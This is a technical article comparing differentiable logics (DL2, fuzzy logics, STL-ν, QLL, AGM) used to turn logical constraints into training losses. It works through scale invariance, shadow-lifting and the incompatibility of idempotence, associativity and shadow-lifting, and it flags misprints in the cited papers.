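Logits are often negative, and the relative difference, in the form that Affeldt and colleagues printed in 2024, ranks false comparisons above true ones whenever x + y is negative. For the false comparison −3 ≤ −5, the gap x − y is 2 and the sum x + y is −8, so the ratio is −0.25. Any negative ratio counts as no violation and scores 1, meaning "true". The true comparison −5 ≤ −3 scores only 0.75. The same reversal occurs for numbers with opposite signs if their sum is negative, so the false 3 ≤ −5 scores 1 and the true −5 ≤ 3 scores 0.

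With this formula, the soundness theorems for Gödel and product logic would be false, because some false comparisons would get the same score as the constant "true". Coq accepted the proofs, so the definition in the code presumably differs from the printed one. According to Dagstuhl Publishing's (2024) record of the code, these definitions are in a file named ldl.v. Dividing by the absolute value of the sum would repair the formula. Then −3 ≤ −5 would score 0.75, −5 ≤ −3 would score 1, and scores for positive numbers would not change.

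The ratio is undefined when x = −y, because its denominator is 0. The 2024 table uses the plain truth value there, so 5 ≤ −5 scores 0. The 2026 table of Affeldt and colleagues, as printed, gives every such pair a score of 1, which makes both 5 ≤ −5 and 5 = −5 fully true.

These slips are less surprising given what the same researchers report about their earlier work. In their 2023 paper, scaling comparisons into the range from 0 to 1 had seemed so obvious that they gave no proof, and the formalisation then exposed errors in the scaling. That paper also contains the mismatch already described between the tanh rule and the worked value for "5 ≤ 3".

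Even the repaired formula gives no gradient for some violated comparisons. If x is positive and y is negative, the gap x − y is at least as large as |x + y|, so the score is exactly 0 and has no gradient. The same happens when y is 0, because the gap divided by the sum is then x/x = 1 for every positive x. In the running example, the rule "y₉ ≤ y₄" scores 0.909 and passes gradient to both logits, but writing it as "y₉ − y₄ ≤ 0" gives a score of 0 and no gradient.

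### Equality, "not equal" and strict inequality

The fuzzy logics, like DL2 and STL-ν, score an equality by the distance between the two numbers, but they use 1 − tanh|x − y| or 1 − |x − y|/|x + y|. "x = y" means the same as "x ≤ y and y ≤ x", and the two versions get the same score in DL2 because one of the two violations is always 0 and the other is |x − y|. They also get the same score in every fuzzy logic, because one of the two comparisons scores 1 and 1 is the identity element of every t-norm.

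QLL fails this check at finite hardness. When x and y are equal, both signed differences are 0, and the log-sum-exp "and" gives −log(2)/p. At p = 1 that is −0.693, so a satisfied equality gets the same score as two logits in the wrong order by 0.693. STL-ν comes close to passing. At ν = 3 its conjunction scores about −0.998·|x − y|, which is 0 when x and y are equal.

"Not equal" is harder to score because only exact equality violates it. DL2's separate rule for it can be written as −ξ·[x = y], where the bracket is 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise. This score is discontinuous at x = y and has slope 0 everywhere else, so gradient descent gets no signal from it.

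DL2 builds strict inequality from the two pieces, reading "x < y" as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". With ξ = 1 and y = 3, the scores near the boundary are:

| x | Is x < 3? | DL2 score of x < 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | no | −0.10 |
| 3.01 | no | −0.01 |
| 3.00 | no | −1 |
| 2.99 | yes | 0 |

The score rises as x approaches 3, drops to −1 at exactly 3 and then jumps to 0. The indicator makes the verdict at the boundary correct, but a network's outputs almost never land exactly on the boundary. Away from that one point, DL2 trains "x < y" exactly as it trains "x ≤ y". (When Affeldt and colleagues restate the definition in 2026, they print the two sides of the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone who copies it would train the network towards the reversed order.)

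Ślusarz and colleagues extend the same construction to the fuzzy logics and STL-ν. In the fuzzy logics, "x ≠ y" scores 1 − [x = y], and a strict inequality behaves much as it does in DL2. In STL-ν, the construction destroys the signed score. "3 ≤ 5" scores 2, but "3 ≠ 5" scores 0 because the indicator is 0. A conjunction whose lowest clause scores 0 also scores 0, so "3 < 5" and "3 < 500" both score 0, and neither has a slope. If only positive scores count as true, as in the 2026 reading of STL-ν, then no strict inequality built this way counts as true.

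An engineer using signed scores is better off treating "<" as "≤", since y − x changes sign at the same place for both. If strictness matters, the engineer can add a small buffer, which works in every translation. For example, "x + 0.01 ≤ y" implies "x < y" and has a continuous score.

### What scale invariance requires

Varnai and Dimarogonas define an atom by a function h of the robot's state. The atom is true when h is at least 0, and its score is the value of h. For "x ≤ y" the natural choice is h = y − x, but twice or a thousand times that difference is at least 0 in the same cases, so logic alone doesn't determine the size of the score. They therefore want the "and" to behave similarly whatever the order of magnitude of its clauses' scores, which the engineer may not know in advance.

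Their definition of scale invariance is that for every α ≥ 0,

A(α·a₁, …, α·a_M) = α·A(a₁, …, a_M),

where A is the score of the conjunction. Ślusarz and colleagues print the condition as α ≤ 0, which must be a misprint. At α = −1 even the minimum would fail, because min(−1, −2) is −2 while −min(1, 2) is −1.

Suppose a robot arm's specification has two clauses. The arm must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, but it is 0.3 m away, which is 0.2 m too close. The gripper must be within 2 mm of its target, but it is 5 mm away, which is 3 mm too far. The wall and gripper clauses score −0.2 and −0.003 in metres, or −200 and −3 in millimetres. If the wall clause comes from a file in metres and the gripper clause from a file in millimetres, the scores are −0.2 and −3.

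| Conjunction | All in metres | All in millimetres | Wall in metres, gripper in millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.2 | −200 | −3 |
| DL2 sum | −0.203 | −203 | −3.2 |
| STL-ν, ν = 3 | −0.1938 | −193.8 | −2.90 |
| QLL, p = 1 | −0.799 | −200.0 | −3.06 |

In the first three rows, the second column is 1,000 times the first, so those conjunctions are scale-invariant. A common factor moves outside the minimum and the sum. In STL-ν, it cancels in the exponents, which contain only the relative distances (aᵢ − m)/m, and the values being averaged are proportional to the scores. Dividing by m causes a problem where m is near 0, which is discussed in the comparison of the criteria.

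### Why QLL fails, and what a change of unit does to it

QLL's exponents contain p·aᵢ, and a common factor in the scores doesn't cancel there. Writing Q_p for the log-sum-exp "and" at hardness p, a short calculation gives

Q_p(α·a, α·b) = −(1/p)·log(e^(−pα·a) + e^(−pα·b)) = α·Q_(αp)(a, b).

Multiplying every score by α is therefore the same as multiplying the hardness p by α and then scaling the result. Switching from metres to millimetres at p = 1 is equivalent to keeping metres and setting p = 1,000, where log-sum-exp is almost exactly the minimum. Using p = 0.001 with millimetres undoes the change. Unlike the sharpness ν of STL-ν, which is a pure number, p has the inverse unit of the scores, so its value means little without that unit.

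Changing the unit affects the direction of training as well as the size of the loss. In metres at p = 1, the wall clause receives 55% of the gradient and the gripper clause 45%, although the wall violation is 67 times larger. In millimetres, the wall clause receives almost all of the gradient. Flinkow and colleagues' weighting by gradient length can correct a loss that is 1,000 times too large, but it can't restore the gripper clause's share of the gradient.

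Logits have no natural unit either, and they can grow during training. If they grow tenfold while p stays fixed, the "and" behaves as if p were ten times larger and passes less gradient to the clauses that aren't the lowest. The possible error of log(n)/p in a disjunction also shrinks relative to the margins.

The arithmetic-geometric mean, an earlier metric for signal temporal logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas compare with the minimum, fails for a similar reason. When all clauses are true, it adds 1 to each score, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1 again. Clauses with scores 1, 10, 10, 10 and 10 give 6.82. If all five scores are 100 times smaller, the result is 0.0814, or 8.14 on the original scale. The formula approaches the arithmetic mean (8.2 here) when the scores are very small and the geometric mean (6.3) when they are very large, so the unit determines which mean the result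 is closer to.

### Disjunctions and fuzzy scores

The definition of scale-invariance covers only conjunctions, so a translation can satisfy it and still depend on the unit. DL2 translates "and" as a sum, which is scale-invariant, but a DL2 formula that contains an "or" generally isn't. DL2 translates "or" as a product, so scaling every violation by α scales the loss of an n-way disjunction by αⁿ. If every atom in "(p or q) and r" is violated by 0.1 m, the loss is 0.1·0.1 + 0.1 = 0.11, and the disjunction accounts for 9% of it. In millimetres the loss is 100·100 + 100 = 10,100, and the disjunction accounts for 99%.

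Among the fuzzy logics, Ślusarz and colleagues mark Gödel as scale-invariant, but not product, Łukasiewicz or Yager. Product logic fails because halving both inputs quarters the result instead of halving it: 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.48, while 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.12. For the same two pairs, Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.4 and 0, and Yager logic with r = 2 gives 0.553 and 0.078. The test only makes sense for scaling factors up to 1, because larger ones can push a score above 1, outside the allowed range.

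But changing the unit differs from halving a fuzzy score, because it changes the numbers inside the atom before they are mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The choice of mapping therefore matters more than the choice of "and". The relative difference doesn't depend on the unit, because a common factor in x and y cancels. For the robot arm, the wall clause "0.5 ≤ 0.3" scores 0.75 and the gripper clause "5 ≤ 2" scores 0.571, in both metres and millimetres. Product logic gives 0.429 in all three columns of the table above, including the one with mixed units, where every scale-invariant conjunction fails.

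Gödel's "and" passes the formal test for scale invariance, but with the tanh rule the robot's conjunction scores 0.803 in metres and, to within a computer's precision, 0 in millimetres. The slope also vanishes in millimetres. The scale-invariance entries in a table of criteria therefore describe only the connective. To predict the effect of changing units, an engineer also needs to know how the atoms are scored.

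None of these results has a machine-checked proof. Affeldt and colleagues formalised shadow-lifting but left scale invariance and weak smoothness to future work. Each positive case has a proof of a line or two, as above, and a single pair of numbers refutes each of the others.

### Normalising the clauses

Scale invariance doesn't help when the clauses have different units, as the last column of the table shows. The minimum there picks the gripper clause, which misses by 3 mm, over the wall clause, which misses by 200 mm. One remedy is to divide each clause's score by a quantity in its own unit before combining them. Dividing by the thresholds gives −0.2/0.5 = −0.4 for the wall and −3/2 = −1.5 for the gripper, whatever units the files use. The gripper clause is still the worse one, but now because its error is 2.5 times the tolerance. Dividing by a positive number preserves the sign, so no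 verdict changes. However, the choice of divisors commits the engineer to a judgement about which violations are equally bad, and a threshold of 0 can't be used as a divisor.

The classifier has a related problem, because the network itself can change the scale. Multiplying all the logits by 0.1 leaves every label unchanged but shrinks the violation in the running example from 0.4 to 0.04, so the DL2 loss falls by 90% while the network still predicts "9". Once every clause holds, a signed score rewards scaling the logits up, which increases the margins without changing the labels. Cross-entropy partly discourages shrinking the logits, because smaller logits make the network less confident on the images it already labels correctly.

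The relative difference rules out this trick but allows another. Adding 100 to every logit turns "2.4 ≤ 2.0" into "102.4 ≤ 102.0", and the score rises from 0.909 to 0.998. Cross-entropy does not penalize this, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The other three scorings also depend only on those differences, so adding a constant leaves them unchanged.

Dividing every margin by the spread of the logits (the largest minus the smallest) blocks both tricks. In the running example the spread is 0.9, and the margins become +0.56 and −0.44 however one shifts or stretches the logits. But if the gradient also passes through the divisor, training can lower the loss by pushing the logit of "7" down to −10. The spread is then 12.4, and the normalised violation of the 9-clause falls to 0.03, although "9" still beats "4" by 0.4. Treating the spread as a constant when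 computing the gradient prevents this.

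## What is shadow-lifting, and which conjunctions have it?

The minimum is sound and doesn't depend on the unit, but its value depends on a single clause. In the running example, "4" beats "7" by 0.5 and trails "9" by 0.4, so the minimum is −0.4. It stays at −0.4 for every value of the logit of "7" up to 2.4. Between 2.0 and 2.4 the 7-clause is false, but the gradient with respect to the logit of "7" is still zero, so training gets no signal to lower that logit until it exceeds 2.4.

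Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem because the lowest-valued clause hides any change in the others. They proposed shadow-lifting as a criterion to rule it out.

### The shadowing problem in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic makes the problem worse because it adds conjunctions over time. The traditional metric scores "always p" by the lowest score of p in the interval, and "eventually p" by the highest. A robot that must always keep clear of a wall is therefore scored only on its closest approach, and staying twice as far away at every other moment would not change the score.

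A reinforcement learning algorithm compares randomly varied controllers by their scores. Suppose a specification's score is the minimum of its three clauses' scores, which are all −1. A variation that raises two of them to −0.5 is an improvement, but the minimum is still −1, the same as if nothing had changed. The score rises only if all three clauses improve at once, which a random change rarely achieves.

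Researchers had already modified the minimum for other reasons. Some replaced it with smooth approximations to make optimisation easier, but lost soundness. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta designed the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) in 2019 to make controllers more robust against noise.

### The arithmetic-geometric mean

The AGM depends on how well all the clauses hold. When they are all true, it is the geometric mean described earlier, which is 6.82 for clauses at 1, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and 1 for five clauses at 1. The minimum is 1 in both cases. Raising any clause raises the geometric mean, so the lowest clause doesn't hide the others.

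The AGM uses a different formula when any clause is false or exactly 0. Varnai and Dimarogonas print it as the average of max(aᵢ, 0), which can't be right because they describe the AGM as both sound and shadow-lifting. That average is never negative, so margins of +0.5 and −0.4 would score +0.25 although the conjunction is false. It is also 0 whenever all clauses are negative, so slightly improving one of them would change nothing. The AGM has both properties if the formula averages min(aᵢ, 0) instead. Margins of +0.5 and −0.4 then score −0.2, and three clauses at −1 score −1. The calculations below use this corrected version.

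The corrected AGM still has two weaknesses. While a conjunction is false, every false clause has the same slope of 1/M, so removing a violation of 0.01 raises the score as much as reducing a violation of 5 by 0.01. The score also jumps when the last false clause becomes true. If one clause scores 0.5 and the other rises through 0, the AGM jumps from 0 to √1.5 − 1, or about 0.225.

### The definition

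Let A be the score of a conjunction with M clauses. It has the shadow-lifting property if, for every number s ≠ 0 and every clause i,

∂A/∂aᵢ > 0 at the point a₁ = a₂ = … = a_M = s.

The test starts with all clauses at the same score. If one clause's score then changes slightly while the others stay fixed, the conjunction's score must change in the same direction at a nonzero rate. This must hold for each clause, whether the shared starting score is positive or negative.

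The table shows the three clauses from above as they rise from −1 to −0.5 one at a time.

| Conjunction | None improved | One improved | Two improved | All improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| AGM | −1 | −0.833 | −0.667 | −0.5 |
| STL-ν, ν = 3 | −1 | −0.961 | −0.879 | −0.5 |
| DL2 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| QLL, p = 1 | −2.099 | −1.958 | −1.794 | −1.599 |

Only the minimum gives no credit for partial progress.

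The minimum fails the formal test because it has no derivative at a tie. Raising one tied clause leaves the minimum unchanged, so the slope in that direction is 0. Lowering that clause by h lowers the minimum by h, so the slope in the other direction is 1. Software still has to return a number at a tie, and Flinkow and colleagues assign 1/2 to each of two tied clauses when they compare gradients with those of the hard connective. Both clauses then have a gradient, but raising only one still doesn't change the minimum.

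The definition excludes s = 0 because no continuous conjunction whose sign follows the truth of its clauses could satisfy it there. If one clause is at 0 and the other is positive, the conjunction is on the boundary between false and true, so its score must be 0. So when two clauses are both at 0, raising one leaves the score at 0. At this point, two-clause STL-ν with ν = 3 has a slope of 0 when one clause rises and about 0.97 when one falls.

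This also explains how the trivial clause y₄ ≤ y₄ damages training under STL-ν. When "4" scores higher than every other class, the trivial clause has the lowest score, 0, and the conjunction's slope with respect to every other clause is 0. Its slope with respect to the trivial clause is 1, but that clause's score is always 0, so the network gets no gradient.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that a conjunction has shadow-lifting if it is idempotent, commutative and differentiable at ties. If all M clauses rise from s to s + ε, idempotence makes the score rise by ε as well, so the M slopes add up to 1. Commutativity makes the slopes equal, so each is 1/M. Power means of positive scores have this slope at ties for every finite exponent. The minimum is idempotent and commutative but lacks shadow-lifting because it has a kink at ties.

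### Building the STL-ν conjunction

Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted a conjunction that keeps the good properties of the minimum and also has shadow-lifting. Their other criteria imply that the conjunction's score must approach the lowest clause score when all the other clause scores grow without limit. A weighted average meets this condition if each clause's weight shrinks to 0 as its score moves away from the lowest.

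The margins −0.1 (for "7") and −0.4 (for "9") illustrate this for a negative lowest score m. With ν = 3 and m = −0.4, the 9-clause has relative gap dᵢ = 0, so it keeps its score and has weight 1. The 7-clause has relative gap (−0.1 + 0.4)/(−0.4) = −0.75. Its effective score, m·e^(dᵢ), is about −0.189, and its weight is e^(−2.25), about 0.105. The weighted average is (−0.4 − 0.189·0.105)/(1 + 0.105), or about −0.380.

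The effective score keeps a false conjunction from getting a positive score. Suppose one clause scores −0.4, five others score +0.5 each, and ν is only 0.5. Each satisfied clause then has a weight of about 0.325. The weighted average of the raw scores would be +0.157, although the conjunction is false, while the weighted average of the effective scores is −0.179.

An effective score is always negative and lies between m and the clause's own score. The upper limit follows from e^d ≥ 1 + d. Multiplying both sides by the negative number m reverses the inequality, so m·e^d ≤ m + m·d, and the right-hand side is the clause's own score. The average is therefore negative and no lower than m, so it approaches 0 as m does.

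When m is positive, all the scores are positive and the formula can average them directly. The gaps are now positive too, so the weights become e^(−ν·dᵢ), which shrinks as the gap grows. For margins of +0.5 and +0.2, the 7-clause has a gap of 1.5 and a weight of e^(−4.5), about 0.011, so the average is about 0.203.

The two branches meet at 0 without the jump that the AGM has there. If one clause scores 0.5 and the other has just risen to 0.01, the first clause has a relative gap of 49 and a weight of e^(−147), so the conjunction's score rounds to 0.01.

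### The slope of STL-ν at a tie

To find the slope, start with all M clauses at a negative score s and raise one of them by a small amount h. The lowest score is still s. The M − 1 unchanged clauses have a gap of 0, and the raised clause has a gap of h/s. Subtracting the old score s from the new one and dividing by h gives

[e^(ν·h/s) / (M − 1 + e^(ν·h/s))] · [(e^(h/s) − 1) / (h/s)].

As h approaches 0, the first bracket approaches 1/M and the second approaches 1, so the slope is 1/M.

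Lowering a clause by h takes a separate calculation because the lowered clause becomes the new minimum, m = s − h. The other M − 1 clauses then have gap g = h/(s − h). For small h, the weighted average is approximately m·(1 + g·(M − 1)/M). Since m·g = h, this equals s − h + h·(M − 1)/M = s − h/M, so the slope is again 1/M.

When s is positive, raising a clause by h changes the score by h·w/(M − 1 + w), where w = e^(−ν·h/s). As h approaches 0, w approaches 1, so the slope approaches 1/M. Lowering the clause gives the same limiting slope. Affeldt and colleagues confirmed this value in Rocq for both signs of s.

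The result doesn't depend on the sharpness ν, so STL-ν lifts the shadow at ties for every finite ν. But ν determines how far from the tie the lifting extends.

### Slopes at a tie for every conjunction

The table gives the slope with respect to one clause when M clauses all have the score s. For the fuzzy logics, s lies strictly between 0 and 1.

| Conjunction | Slope at a tie | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|
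| Minimum (also Gödel) | 0 upwards, 1 downwards | no |
| AGM | 1/M | yes |
| STL-ν | 1/M | yes |
| QLL, log-sum-exp | 1/M | yes |
| DL2 (also QLL's linear "and") | 1 | yes |
| Product | s^(M−1) | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if s > 1 − 1/M; 0 if s is lower | no |
| Yager | M^(1/r − 1) if s > 1 − M^(−1/r); 0 if s is lower | no |

DL2 adds the clause scores, so raising any clause by h raises the sum by h. Product logic multiplies them, so its slope for one clause is the product of the other scores. QLL isn't idempotent, because M clauses tied at s score s − log(M)/p instead of s. But the offset log(M)/p doesn't change when all the clauses rise together, so the slope for each clause at a tie is still 1/M.

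The Łukasiewicz and Yager conjunctions lack shadow-lifting because they cut scores off at 0. Łukasiewicz logic subtracts every clause's shortfall from 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. In a ten-label classifier, the correct label has nine rivals, so the conjunction has nine clauses. If they all have the same score, the conjunction is positive only when that score is above 8/9. Under relative-difference scoring of comparisons, the rival logits must then be less than 25% above the correct label's logit. If they are higher, the conjunction scores 0, and a small improvement in any one clause doesn't change that.

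Above the threshold, Łukasiewicz logic passes the full slope of 1 to every clause, like DL2. It fails to be shadow-lifting only at low scores, while Gödel logic fails at every tie. The Łukasiewicz failure can be worse in practice, because no clause receives any gradient when the network is furthest from the rule, whereas Gödel logic always passes gradient to its lowest clause.

Raising Yager's parameter r lowers the threshold where the flat region ends. With nine clauses, the threshold is about 0.667 for r = 2 and 0.197 for r = 10. But a larger r also brings the conjunction closer to the minimum, so it gradually replaces one failure with the other.

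Product logic satisfies shadow-lifting at every score above 0 because the definition only requires a positive slope, but that slope can be tiny. With nine clauses, it is about 0.43 when every clause scores 0.9 and about 0.004 when every clause scores 0.5.

At a tie, every commutative conjunction that has a derivative gives all clauses the same slope. The gradient therefore has the same direction whether that slope is 1, 1/M or s^(M−1), and only its length varies. Flinkow and colleagues rescale the logical loss by the length of its gradient, which removes this difference. If all clauses are tied and the atoms are scored the same way, their method would train a network identically with DL2, product logic, STL-ν or QLL. The conjunctions differ only away from ties, where the definition of shadow-lifting imposes no condition.

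### Away from ties

Each cell in the next table gives two slopes, the first with respect to the margin of "4" over "7" and the second with respect to the margin of "4" over "9".

| Conjunction | Margins −0.4 and −0.4 | Margins −0.1 and −0.4 | Margins +0.5 and −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | no derivative | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| AGM | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| DL2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
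| STL-ν, ν = 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.092 and 0.973 | −0.003 and 0.995 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.426 and 0.574 | 0.289 and 0.711 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.182 and 0.818 | 0.011 and 0.989 |

The STL-ν row contains negative slopes. With margins of −0.1 and −0.4, "7" still outranks "4", but improving the 7-clause would lower the score, so gradient descent on this conjunction would raise the logit of "7" slightly. The margin of "4" over "7" would still improve, but only because of the 9-clause, which makes the same step raise the logit of "4" by about ten times as much.

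For a fixed lowest score, an STL-ν conjunction scores highest when the second clause is a certain distance above it. With two clauses, a lowest score of −0.4 and ν = 3, the conjunction peaks at about −0.369 when the second clause scores about −0.25, then falls back towards −0.4 as that clause improves further. The gap at the peak is about 88% of the size of the lowest score for ν = 1, 37% for ν = 3 and 12% for ν = 10. A larger ν therefore gives shadow-lifting over a narrower range of gaps. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that their other criteria make the decline after the peak unavoidable.

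QLL doesn't have this problem. Written for truth scores, the slope of its log-sum-exp "and" with respect to clause i is

e^(−p·aᵢ) / (e^(−p·a₁) + … + e^(−p·a_M)).

Every exponential is positive, so every slope is positive at all finite scores, not just at ties. Flinkow and colleagues state this as a proposition for two clauses. The slopes always add up to 1, and the clause with the lowest score has the largest slope. The hardness p controls how unevenly the conjunction divides the gradient, as the last two rows of the table show.

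A positive slope can still be too small to affect training. If p times the gap between two clauses exceeds about 17, the higher clause's slope is less than one ten-millionth of the lower one's. When both clauses depend on the same weight with similar strength, single-precision arithmetic rounds the smaller contribution away. At p = 10, a gap of about 1.7 logits is enough for this to happen.

Like QLL, DL2 and product logic have conjunctions with positive slopes. DL2's sum has a slope of 1 with respect to every clause score, and product logic has a positive slope wherever all scores are above 0. But in both logics a satisfied comparison has a constant score, so no gradient passes through it to the logits. QLL's signed comparisons still pass on a gradient once they are satisfied. Flinkow and colleagues value this because adversarial training searches for the worst permitted perturbation of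 each image, and that search needs a gradient even when the rule holds for the original image.

### Three readings of one word

Researchers have used "shadow-lifting" for different conditions, and whether STL-ν has it depends on which one is used. Affeldt and colleagues keep the original condition, which applies only where all clauses are equal. Slusarz and colleagues leave out that restriction, so their printed condition requires a positive slope wherever no clause scores 0. Flinkow and colleagues describe a shadow-lifting connective as differentiable and strictly increasing in each entry.

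STL-ν meets only the original 2020 condition, since the table above contains negative slopes at margins that are neither tied nor zero. Slusarz and colleagues and Flinkow and colleagues both list it as shadow-lifting, which is correct under the 2020 condition but not under the conditions they print beside that claim. DL2's sum meets all three conditions, as does product logic for scores above 0. QLL also meets them, and its log-sum-exp "and" was designed to pass gradient to every clause.

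Flinkow and colleagues count both STL-ν and QLL as shadow-lifting. But when they compare the gradient of each conjunction with that of the hard connective, they find that STL-ν's deviates quite strongly. They suggest that this may explain why STL-ν trains less well than QLL.

### Disjunctions

Varnai and Dimarogonas define shadow-lifting only for "and". They derive "or" from "and" by reversing the signs of the inputs and the output, so their "or" also has a slope of 1/M at ties. QLL's log-sum-exp "or" has the same slope at ties.

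DL2's "or" multiplies the violations. If M parts are all violated by v, the slope for each part is v^(M−1). With three parts, the slope is 0.01 when v is 0.1 and 100 when v is 10. In product logic, if all M parts have truth score s, the slope is (1 − s)^(M−1), which shrinks as the parts become truer. In Łukasiewicz logic, the slope for every part is 1 until the scores add up to 1, and 0 after that. Gödel's maximum has no derivative at ties.

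It is less clear that an "or" should lift shadows. An "or" holds if any one of its parts does, so a network may do better by concentrating on the part closest to holding. Affeldt and colleagues leave extending shadow-lifting to other connectives for future work.

### Other measures for signal temporal logic

*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger et al., 2021) compares six metrics and lists which are shadow-lifting. It loosely describes a metric as shadow-lifting if it increases when a robot makes partial progress towards the specification.

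| Measure | How it works | Verdict of Dhonthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Space robustness | minimum and maximum | no |
| LSE | log-sum-exp in place of minimum and maximum | no |
| Smooth | combination of LSE and AGM | no |
| AGM | arithmetic and geometric means | yes |
| Avg | combines how well and how soon a signal meets the specification | yes |
| NEW | STL-ν | yes |

Dhonthi and colleagues' verdicts on space robustness, AGM and STL-ν agree with the slopes calculated above, but their verdict on LSE doesn't. They mark LSE as not shadow-lifting, while Flinkow and colleagues mark the same function as shadow-lifting. The calculation supports Flinkow and colleagues, because the log-sum-exp "and" is the function QLL uses, with a scaling factor k in place of p, and its slope at a tie is 1/M. It also rises with partial progress, so it meets the looser description as well. Dhonthi and colleagues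 also mark LSE as scale-invariant, which the earlier calculation for QLL rules out.

They give no formula for Smooth robustness or Avg. If Smooth robustness scores a conjunction with log-sum-exp or the arithmetic-geometric mean, the slope at a tie is 1/M, so their "no" is wrong there too. Their "yes" for Avg rests on their judgement alone. They add that Avg can't score specifications with nested temporal operators, such as "always eventually visit the charging station".

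The way a conjunction's slope depends on the number of clauses matters for the temporal operators. Varnai and Dimarogonas treat "always" as a conjunction over M evenly spaced moments and let M grow without limit, which turns the sums in their formula into integrals. With a slope of 1/M at a tie, sampling the signal more finely reduces the effect of each moment, but the slopes still add up to 1. DL2's sum has a slope of 1 for each moment, so sampling a ten-second signal every 0.02 seconds instead of every 0.2 seconds would multiply the total slope by about ten, even though the specification and the robot's movement are the same.

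## Which of the criteria cannot hold together?

Dividing DL2's sum by the number of clauses would stop finer sampling from inflating its total slope, but averaging isn't associative. Averaging −1 with −2 gives −1.5, and averaging that with −4 gives −2.75. Averaging −2 with −4 first, then averaging the result with −1, gives −2.

A better formula wouldn't avoid this loss, because some of the criteria contradict one another. Every translation has to give something up.

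### Idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting

Flinkow et al. and Affeldt et al. both credit Varnai and Dimarogonas with a theorem that no conjunction can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. Varnai and Dimarogonas's 2020 paper contains only a two-sentence remark on the subject, in which they attribute the loss of associativity to shadow-lifting alone. The theorem is nevertheless true and has a short proof.

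Let A(a, b) be a conjunction that is differentiable at ties, and pick a tie s ≠ 0. Hold the second clause at s and write g(a) = A(a, s). Idempotence gives g(s) = s. Associativity gives

A(A(a, s), s) = A(a, A(s, s)).

The left side is g(g(a)), and the right side is g(a) because A(s, s) = s, so g(g(a)) = g(a) for every a. Differentiating both sides at a = s gives g′(s)·g′(s) = g′(s), so the slope g′(s) is either 0 or 1. The same argument with the first clause held at s shows that the other slope is also 0 or 1.

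If both clauses rise by h, idempotence gives A(s + h, s + h) = s + h, so the two slopes add up to 1. One slope is therefore 1 and the other 0, but shadow-lifting requires both to be positive.

If the conjunction is also commutative, its two slopes at a tie must be equal, so they cannot be 0 and 1. A commutative, idempotent and associative "and" therefore has no derivative at ties. The minimum, for example, has a kink there. Without commutativity, the function A(a, b) = a, which ignores the second clause, meets every other criterion.

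Associativity and shadow-lifting contradict each other only if the conjunction is also idempotent. Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that an associative conjunction would give clauses at 1, 1 and 1 + ε the same score as clauses at 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε, even though the second set is better, because both would reduce to the pair 1 and 1 + ε. That reduction merges two equal clauses into one, which is idempotence. DL2's sum is associative and shadow-lifting, but it doesn't merge equal clauses, and it ranks such sets correctly. For example, −1, −1 and −0.9 score −2.9, while −1, −0.9 and −0.9 score −2.8.

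Without associativity, the way clauses are grouped affects how strongly training works on each one. STL-ν gives three tied clauses a slope of 1/3 each if it combines them all at once. If it combines the first two and then combines the result with the third, the chain rule gives slopes of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. With nine tied clauses combined from left to right, the last gets 1/2 and the first two get 1/256 each. These slopes do not depend on the sharpness ν. To avoid the problem, Varnai and Dimarogonas define their "and" on all M clauses together, so implementations of STL-ν have to flatten nested conjunctions first.

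QLL also has slopes of 1/2 at a two-way tie, but the grouping of clauses doesn't matter. Two clauses at s combine to s − log(2)/p instead of s, and this small departure from idempotence is what restores associativity. Because the pair's value is lower than the third clause's value of s, the outer "and" gives the pair two thirds of the gradient instead of half, and each clause ends up with 1/3.

Under the stronger reading of shadow-lifting used by Flinkow and colleagues, where the conjunction is strictly increasing in each entry, the proof doesn't need derivatives. Suppose A(s, s) = s. As before, associativity gives A(A(a, s), s) = A(a, s) for every a. A strictly increasing function can't give the same result for two different inputs, so A(a, s) = a, and likewise A(s, b) = b. This makes s an identity element. At most one score can therefore satisfy idempotence, since if s and t were both identity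 elements, A(s, t) would equal both. This score is 0 in DL2 and 1 in product logic, if we exclude 0, where the product stops increasing. QLL has no such score among the finite numbers.

### Why DL2 clips at zero

DL2 clips satisfied comparisons to zero so that their surpluses cannot offset violations in the sum. If it added signed margins instead, a clause that holds by 3 and another that fails by 1 would give 3 + (−1) = 2, a positive total even though the conjunction is false.

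The argument about identity elements explains why the cut-off must make the score flat wherever a comparison holds. If the conjunction is associative and strictly increasing, and "true and true" must score the same as "true", then "true" can have only one score, which is 0 in DL2 and 1 in product logic. A comparison that holds by 0.001 must therefore get the same score as one that holds by 1,000.

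Clipping makes the loss flat once the rule holds. Neither training nor the search for harmful perturbations then gets a gradient from the rule, so a network can settle close to the boundary.

QLL avoids this cost by keeping signed scores, at the price of an incomplete "and".

### Which associative conjunctions remain

János Aczél proved in the 1940s that any continuous, associative operation on an interval that is strictly increasing in both arguments has the form f⁻¹(f(a) + f(b)) for some continuous, strictly monotonic function f. A conjunction with these properties is therefore addition on a transformed scale.

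| f(a) | Conjunction | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| a | a + b | DL2 |
| log a | a·b | Product, for scores above 0 |
| e^(−p·a) | −(1/p)·log(e^(−p·a) + e^(−p·b)) | QLL |

Łukasiewicz and Yager logic also add transformed scores, but they cut the result off at 0, which makes them flat at low scores, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

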